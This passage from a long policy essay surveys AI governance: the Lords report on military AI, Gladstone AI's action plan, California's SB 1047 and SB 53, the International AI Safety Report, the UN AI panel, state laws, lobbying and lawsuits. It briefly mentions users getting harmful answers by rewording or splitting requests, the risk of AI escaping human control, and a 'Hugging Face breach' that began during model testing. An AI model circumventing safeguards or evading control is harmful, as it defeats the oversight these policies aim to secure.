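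The peers wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The government promised only that humans would keep political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which does not rule out AI at any stage before the decision to use them. The peers also called for quick agreement on an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but the government thought existing humanitarian law was effective and wanted discussions to stay with the CCW experts.

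In several places the government "entirely agrees" with the peers and says it is already doing what they ask. Critics cited in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* thought the reply merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen. When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, said the government agreed with the advice in the report's title, to proceed with caution, according to Parallel Parliament.

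### What became of a definition

The committee of peers recommended that Britain adopt an operational definition of an autonomous weapon. The peers thought that not having one made it harder to set policy and to take a full part in international talks, and they saw "no good reason" for the lack, since other states had adopted flexible definitions.

They therefore asked the government to adopt two definitions "without further delay". Their definition of a fully autonomous weapon was close to the Pentagon's, but covered only lethal force. They defined a partially autonomous weapon as one that would make some of the decisions in critical functions such as identifying or intercepting a target.

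The government refused. Its technical reason was that the definitions depend on what a system could do and ignore the controls on it, so a ban based on them might cover a weapon that never acts autonomously in practice. Its political reason was that people in the debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, and the government called this a threat to British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine.

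The technical objection is fair, but the ministry could have met it by suggesting better wording. The political objection applies to any wording, because the ministry rejected a definition for much the same reason the peers wanted one, which is that it would help people make rules.

No bill followed from the recommendation after this reply. According to Parallel Parliament, the Lords debated the report on a motion to "take note" of it, which does not oblige ministers to act. The committee's page on the UK Parliament site lists no current inquiries, so the peers who asked for the definition are not pursuing it there.

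In September 2026 the CCW experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, which Britain, like any other CCW state, could have blocked. By not blocking it, Britain moved some way towards what it had refused in 2024, but the description was negotiated in Geneva and the ministry does not have to use it at home.

### A small firm and a large plan

The State Department commissioned its study from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm founded a year earlier to write such reports and brief officials. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* dates the commission to November 2022. A description quoted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* puts it in October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The study covered the dangers of AI being used as a weapon and of AI escaping human control.

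Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, proposed far more than the peers had. Claims Journal (2024) sets out their sequence:

1. Put interim safeguards in place, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI.
2. Use the time this gains to develop basic oversight and the government's own expertise.
3. Pass laws on responsible AI development, with a new regulatory agency to enforce them.
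4. Extend these rules to other countries.

The plan's title refers to the principle of using overlapping controls so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. The firm also wanted regulation of the computing power used to train models and more money for safety research, according to CDO Magazine.

The title page has a disclaimer, much like the one on the British evidence volume of 2014, that the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the US government. Gladstone AI still used the commission as a credential, referring to "our State Department-commissioned Action Plan" in a press release for its later guide for Congress. The same release quotes Steve Bunnell, a former adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, who says the firm had prepared the department's leaders for generative AI well before ChatGPT. Gladstone chose this testimonial itself,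 but if Bunnell is right, its private briefings may have mattered more than its report.

A department that buys a study does not have to respond to it publicly, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials rejected a proposal or never considered it. Congress had not created the proposed agency by December 2026. The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, but the restrictions are poor evidence of Gladstone's influence because they began in October 2022, well before the firm finished its study.

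### California after the veto

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. He then convened a group of experts to advise on what the state should do instead, according to Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group. They released a draft report in March 2025 and took public comments before publishing the final version in June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

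Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, offered legislators principles instead of a bill, under the motto "trust but verify". According to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025), they supported more transparency from companies, incident reports to the authorities, and regulatory thresholds that can change with the technology. MLex's *California working group releases report on frontier AI policy* (2025) says they also supported protection for whistleblowers.

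Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, three months later. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Although these measures match the experts' advice, the vetoed bill had already contained versions of all three. It had also contained CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, though a website hosting a copy of Bommasani and Singer's report lists CalCompute among the provisions the experts informed.

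The experts' contribution probably mattered more for its political effect than for any new ideas. The governor had rejected one AI safety bill and needed grounds for signing another, which his own advisers had now given him. They were also lucky that the man who asked for their advice could sign a law and that a legislator was ready to write one. Gladstone had neither advantage, and the peers were advising a ministry they had just criticised.

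### A report that gives no advice

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a shared account of the science. The British government commissioned one, the International AI Safety Report, according to the report's office (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute houses part of the secretariat. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the project. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

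For the second edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The advisers commented on drafts, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the writers had full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line.

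These reports describe ways of managing risk and how well they work, but make no policy recommendations. For example, they explain that users still get harmful answers out of AI models by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps, but they don't recommend whether governments should make companies fix this before releasing a model.

Bengio and colleagues aim to help with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Beckstead and Ord faced a similar problem in 2014 and argued that high stakes justify some action without proof, whereas Bengio and colleagues leave that judgement to the reader.

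The reports make no recommendations, so it is impossible to show that a government adopted or refused their advice. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, although the second also made no recommendations and American researchers and companies contributed to it.

In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that AI is advancing faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". He also argued for an international agreement, speaking as an AI researcher rather than as the report's chair.

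### The UN's forty experts

An advisory body to the secretary-general proposed the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office. States committed themselves to the idea in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The General Assembly set up the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. States may have accepted the recommendation because they were agreeing only to receive information, not to follow instructions.

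Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The members had about three months to write a preliminary report, and met once in person and more than 60 times online. Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers a wider range of harms than Bengio's other report. In one example, machine translation in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. But the General Assembly limited the panel to civilian matters, so it may not examine autonomous weapons.

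The panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its members go slightly beyond this when they call for more sustained talks between AI companies, governments and scientists, and name a platform at the UN as "one promising option". A UN office coordinates the panel's secretariat, so a body that the UN supports is suggesting a larger role for the UN.

António Guterres, the secretary-general, had no such limits when he launched the report. The panel had described a dilemma between acting early and waiting, but he drew "a single lesson" from the report and told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). A week later, all 193 member states could discuss the findings in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes that meeting as one of several rival gatherings. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027,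 according to a United Nations press release.

### Why some experts only assess

Whether a report makes recommendations or only assesses risk depends more on its mandate than on who writes it. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer gave advice as the lead writers of the California report, but could not do so as members of the writing group for Bengio's 2026 report.

A governor can ask for advice because he can decide for himself whether to take it. Thirty governments have different interests, and if their nominees had to agree on whether to license AI companies, they would soon be negotiating for their governments. Apart from this practical problem, scientists can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority on how much of that risk a country should accept in return for cheaper medicine.

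When a report recommends a policy, readers who dislike the policy may start to doubt the analysis behind it. The Ministry of Defence resisted a definition because others might use it to argue for a ban, though it accepted that the peers did not intend this.

A drawback of assessments is that nobody has to reply to them. By contrast, the British government had to give reasons for refusing a definition, and critics could then attack those reasons. If Bengio and colleagues write that safeguards have serious limitations, one government can pass a strict law, another can fund research, and a third can do nothing, and all can claim to have taken the science into account.

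Assessors also influence policy by choosing which risks to cover. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition had covered. It says that the UN panel and others can deal with these. This division of work is sensible, but if a minister reads only one of the reports, its coverage will influence which dangers they think matter.

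### Who chose the authors?

Drone Wars UK complained that the Lords committee came entirely from Britain's political and military establishment. One member of the committee, Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, opened his speech in the 2024 debate by declaring that he advised three companies, including the arms manufacturer Thales, according to Parallel Parliament. Declaring that interest did not remove it, but the committee still criticised the ministry and asked for an international instrument to prohibit some weapons, which one would not expect from a captured committee. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) calls the report "hardly radical" but finds useful recommendations in it.

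Gladstone's interest is more direct, because a firm that briefs officials on the dangers of AI will get more work if they think the dangers are large. This is a reason to check its claims, though the same is true of any consultant, and the firm interviewed many people outside its own circle.

In California, Newsom chose advisers after vetoing a bill. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had publicly opposed that bill and ran an AI company. Dawn Song, a senior adviser to the group, was at Berkeley then and at Meta when she signed Pacing the Frontier a year later. The best protection was the public draft, because critics could object before the text was final.

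OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts of Bengio's 2026 report. The companies know things about their models that outsiders do not, so leaving them out would have made the report less accurate. The writers did not have to accept the companies' comments, and they also sent drafts to about 30 civil society organisations. But the report does not include the comments, so readers cannot see what the companies asked for.

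Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) criticised the British-led project for its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short mandate. The project has since become a series, and the UN panel includes many more countries, but the scope is now deliberately narrower.

### Old evidence

The February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025. If a minister relies on it until a new edition appears a year later, the evidence will be about 14 months old. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the systems would be able to complete tasks four to eleven times longer after 14 months.

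In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The Hugging Face breach in July makes that assessment look less reassuring, although it does not meet their definition, since OpenAI was able to respond by pausing its training.

The writers published an interim update in October 2025 and argued in Transformer that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". The UN panel plans short briefs on particular subjects between its annual reports. Recommendations can stay current longer than descriptions of what AI can do. The peers' definition of a fully autonomous weapon does not depend on which model is currently best, and the Californian experts wanted thresholds that legislators could adjust.

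### Consensus and dissent

Bengio's team tries not to hide disagreements among the report's hundred contributors behind cautious wording. According to the 2025 edition, as quoted in a seminar by Ali Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, experts "disagree on what to expect even in the coming months and years" (Knott, in *2025 AI Safety Report*). The 2026 edition includes four scenarios for progress up to 2030, from stagnation to rapid acceleration.

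The contributors disagree too. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both fear that AI could end human civilisation, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Arvind Narayanan, who had called the pause letter misleading, was also a senior adviser, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. None of them had to endorse the whole text. The UN panel claims only "broad consensus" and does not expect its members to agree with every point. This lets people with opposing views work on one document, but readers can't tell who objected to what.

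The UN panel has had more trouble recording disagreement. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, criticizes the panel for repeating a company's account of how its model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD without mentioning that others dispute what this proves. According to the post, a much cheaper model had reproduced the attack. Reproducing an attack is easier than finding the flaw in the first place, so the company's claim may well be right. But the General Assembly asked the panel to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and anyone could have found this dispute online.

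## Lobbying, elections and lawsuits

Experts can recommend a rule, but it binds AI companies only once a government adopts it. In most American states, a legislator must introduce a bill, two chambers must pass it and the governor must sign it. Courts can then strike down the law, and Congress can override it. Opponents can defeat a rule at any of these stages.

### California's first attempt

In February 2024 Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have needed a way to turn their models off. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation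 for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* lists further duties, including annual audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Supporters and opponents of California's AI safety bill both wrote letters. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. OpenAI wrote that Congress should make such rules, and eight Californian Democrats in Congress asked for a veto before the bill had passed. Anthropic asked for amendments and got several of them. It then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it still found parts "concerning or ambiguous", as West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports.

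The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. An override would have needed 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

Newsom argued in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. Wiener had defended that limit as a way to spare small companies. He also rejected the charge that the bill dealt with imaginary dangers, and told KQED that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons.

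Newsom's argument about small models does not explain why he signed SB 53 exactly a year later. That law also covers only the largest models, leaving out small, specialised ones, and reserves its main duties for companies with revenues above $500 million. It differs mainly in what it requires of companies.

### What three states kept

Readers can follow each provision from one law to the next in two published comparisons, *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and *Frontier AI Goes Federal* from the Future of Privacy Forum.

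| | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (2025) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yes, every year | Optional | Optional | Yes, every year from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours (Future of Privacy Forum) or 15 days (CSIS) |
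| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Duties for companies that rent out computing power | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, which CSIS describes as one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047. Wiener added outside audits to the new bill in July 2025, after Newsom's experts had recommended independent evaluation, but the legislature removed them before the final vote. Developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. SB 53 did add losing control of a model to the list of dangers that companies must assess.

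New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. An early version required audits and protected whistleblowers, but both provisions were dropped. Governor Kathy Hochul had until December to sign, and she threatened a veto to bargain for a text close to California's SB 53. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will pass agreed amendments afterwards, so the text they vote for may never take effect as written. Transformer headlined its report "Hochul guts the RAISE Act". The act, which applies from January 2027, does require faster incident reports than SB 53, and large developers must keep the state informed about who owns them.

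Illinois then restored the audit requirement that the other two states had removed. Under SB 315, large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. The audits check whether a company follows its own safety plan, which it can change as long as it publishes the new version. Auditors can therefore catch a company that violates its plan more easily than one whose plan is too weak.

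CSIS concludes that the most burdensome proposals failed and that those resembling existing company practice became law. This is a modest result for two years of campaigning, but companies that used to publish safety plans voluntarily can no longer simply stop. The sponsors of the three laws do not think their work is enough. Bores and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that coordinated pacing by the AI companies was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

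### Other places to stop a law

The White House helped to stop a similar bill in Utah, HB 286, by the Republican Doug Fiefia. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a state House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the state senate.

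Trade groups often wait until a bill reaches the governor to oppose it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

Opponents can also sue once a law has passed. Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI Act of 2024, and the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. His order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that a president has no authority to erase state law,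 but Colorado's case shows that the federal government can still defeat a law by making it expensive to defend.

Congress could override state AI laws. In 2025, a large budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### What a charity may do

Many of the organisations in these disputes are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, these charities may not support or oppose candidates for office, and they may lobby only to a limited extent.

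Under the default rule, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, which is a vague limit. Most charities can choose a numerical limit instead. They may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual spending on charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year may use $250,000 for lobbying, and one that spends $17 million reaches the cap. Charities may spend no more than a quarter of the allowance on urging the public to contact legislators.

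The definition of lobbying covers only attempts to influence specific legislation, so a charity can publish a balanced study of AI audits, advise an agency on a regulation or bring a lawsuit without using any of its lobbying allowance.

Groups that want to do more lobbying or election work set up a separate organisation under section 501(c)(4). It can lobby without limit and can support candidates as long as that is not its main activity, but its donors get no tax deduction. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, is a charity, and its separate Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they disclose their donors and don't coordinate their spending with candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation can give money to a super PAC while keeping its own donors private, which weakens the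 disclosure rule.

### The 2026 midterms

The AI industry's largest campaign group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It raised $125 million that year. It wants a single national policy and opposes what it considers a patchwork of state laws. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of the main pro-safety fundraising operation, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

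The contest was therefore partly between AI companies. Anthropic's money helped safety advocates compete, but it also made them easier for opponents to attack, because voters who distrust AI companies might reasonably ask why one of them is paying for stricter rules.

After the November election, Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, though it did not think AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), however, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, though this may have had more to do with concern about electricity bills than about superintelligence.

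It is hard to say what the spending achieved. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In a wave of that size, many candidates would have won without help from an AI group. A campaign group can also improve its record by backing people who are already ahead.

Fiefia's result in Utah is more informative. Four months after the White House letter, he challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Opposing a Republican White House on AI did not stop him from winning, though the result does not show that his AI bill was the reason he won.

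### Persuading MPs one at a time

Staff at ControlAI, a British nonprofit, began writing to members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures in late 2024 to ask for meetings. They did not know most of these politicians. At the meetings they explained the risk of extinction from AI, answered questions and then asked the politician to support a public statement. Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the briefings, reported in May 2025 that the group had met more than 70 politicians, few of whom had known much about the subject.

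The statement says that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. It also praises specialised AI for science and medicine, so a politician can sign without appearing to oppose technology. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne.

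ControlAI tries to persuade current legislators, whereas American campaign groups try to change who gets elected. ControlAI's approach suits Britain, where strict limits on election spending leave less room for outside money. Briefings can prepare MPs to support or amend a bill, but ministers control most of Parliament's time, and a hundred supporters across both Houses cannot force them to introduce one. A few people in government usually make that decision, and at the end of 2025 the government had still not published the bill it had promised in 2024.

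### An accord without penalties

The main agreement in force in Washington is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who calls all AI "super intelligence". They agreed to measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

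The White House set the deadlines in early December. The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors might use, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

Nobody can fine a company for leaving the accord. The accord could still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but the promise must be specific enough to tell whether a company broke it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

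### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan, is the least demanding. It would have licensed private organisations evaluate the companies, and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent evaluators, but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

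Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. But most of these measures would start only after 18 months.

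The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Maloy says it would allow Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act once had a Republican sponsor too. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the drafters split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

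As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including audits. In November Trahan changed this to a federal minimum that lets stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes these changes. Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, so Trahan may have lost her Republican partner by protecting state laws.

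Narrower bills respond to particular events. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a direct response to the open letter Pacing the Frontier, which is stronger evidence of influence than most open letters have. The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, followed the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill might not apply to the breach that prompted it, because it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

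All these bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto whatever they pass. He has dismissed warnings of an AI takeover as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

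### One national rule or fifty

The industry objects most often to the number of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argues that states could define AI products differently and impose conflicting duties, and that small businesses would suffer most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue expected from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

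The objection has some force for chatbots, deepfakes and hiring software, where thousands of companies may have to follow many different laws. It is weak for frontier safety, because the three state laws share much of their content and their main duties fall on a handful of very large companies that can afford to file incident reports in all three states.

Opponents of SB 1047 also predicted that regulation would drive AI companies out of California. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the leading companies have stayed and released more models than ever. But SB 53 left out the provisions they disliked most, so this does not prove that SB 1047 would have been harmless.

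Some companies accept strict-sounding rules but want only Congress to make them. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the state laws into federal law and then override the states, a plan it called "reverse federalism". Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that companies might face neither state laws nor federal tests for several years, because Congress can override state laws at once but the tests on which OpenAI's federal system depends do not exist yet. Under OpenAI's plan, the government's evaluators also could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse releases that fail its tests.

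Fiefia responds to the proposal for a temporary override by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states. Alan Butler of EPIC would have Congress match the strongest state protections, which would give the industry most of the uniformity it wants without weakening any rule. Schruers says he wants a harmonised approach and not preemption for its own sake, so he and Butler could in principle agree. But a federal minimum would let any state go further, so the companies would have to keep fighting bills one state at a time.

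### Sued for slowing down and for going on

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with him. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. If four carmakers agreed to delay better engines, their customers could sue, and the subscribers see a slowdown in AI the same way. But it is difficult for them to prove an agreement. Companies may say the same thing in public because they believe it, and courts do not normally treat matching opinions as a conspiracy. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even if the regulation would reduce competition.

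The legal risk of a slowdown therefore depends on its form. Asking Washington to limit everyone is fairly safe, but the jointly negotiated pacing framework that Bores and colleagues requested is riskier because the companies would be making the agreement among themselves. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Even if the subscribers lose, the companies' lawyers may become more cautious about what executives discuss with competitors.

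On 12 November a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's law against unfair business practices. That law is broad, and under it a judge can order a company to stop a practice that is unlawful or unfair. The nonprofits cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

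The nonprofits face two obstacles. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice, although an organisation can sometimes count what it spent responding to the practice. Judges may also decline to settle complicated questions of economic policy that they think belong to legislators. California's legislature has already addressed frontier AI, choosing safety plans and incident reports rather than a halt. Even without winning, the nonprofits might gain something if the case gets far enough for them to demand the companies' internal documents.

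The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit used executives' warnings as evidence of collusion, and other plaintiffs used such warnings in November as evidence of danger. Executives who want to avoid both kinds of suit have a reason to say less in public about the risks. A court could halt all five companies without creating an antitrust problem, because they would be obeying an order instead of making an agreement with each other. No company would then have to stop alone, though developers outside the case, including those in China, could continue.

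## What is known about the effects of advocacy

Advocates on AI risk hope that people will notice a warning and change their opinions, that governments or companies will then change policy, and that the new policy will make a disaster less likely. Success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next, but campaigners often treat press coverage as influence, or a new institution as proof that the world is safer.

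In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development, and 69% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be a large audience. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was already saying "We can't pause", because China would not. The accord the companies signed with the White House later that month has no penalties.

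### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measures how one event changed its audience's opinions. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

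People answered the same questions anonymously before and after the event. One asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The seven possible answers ranged from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 of them across both surveys. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and newcomers' answers changed most.

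| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The 60% in the top row is nine people. The study also had no control group, so nobody can tell whether Soares's arguments persuaded people or whether they wanted to agree with a speaker who was standing in front of them. An audience at a talk on some other aspect of AI would have made a useful comparison. The lack of a control group matters less than usual here, since little else is likely to have changed the audience's minds during an event of about an hour.

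The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate before the talk was about 50%, whereas AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Soares and Kestin were also studying their own event. They acknowledge most of these limits. They asked their questions on the evening of the talk, and the changes may have faded within a month.

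### Experts who read the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning, and 111 took part. Each rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read a short, randomly assigned text and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The control group read a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI.

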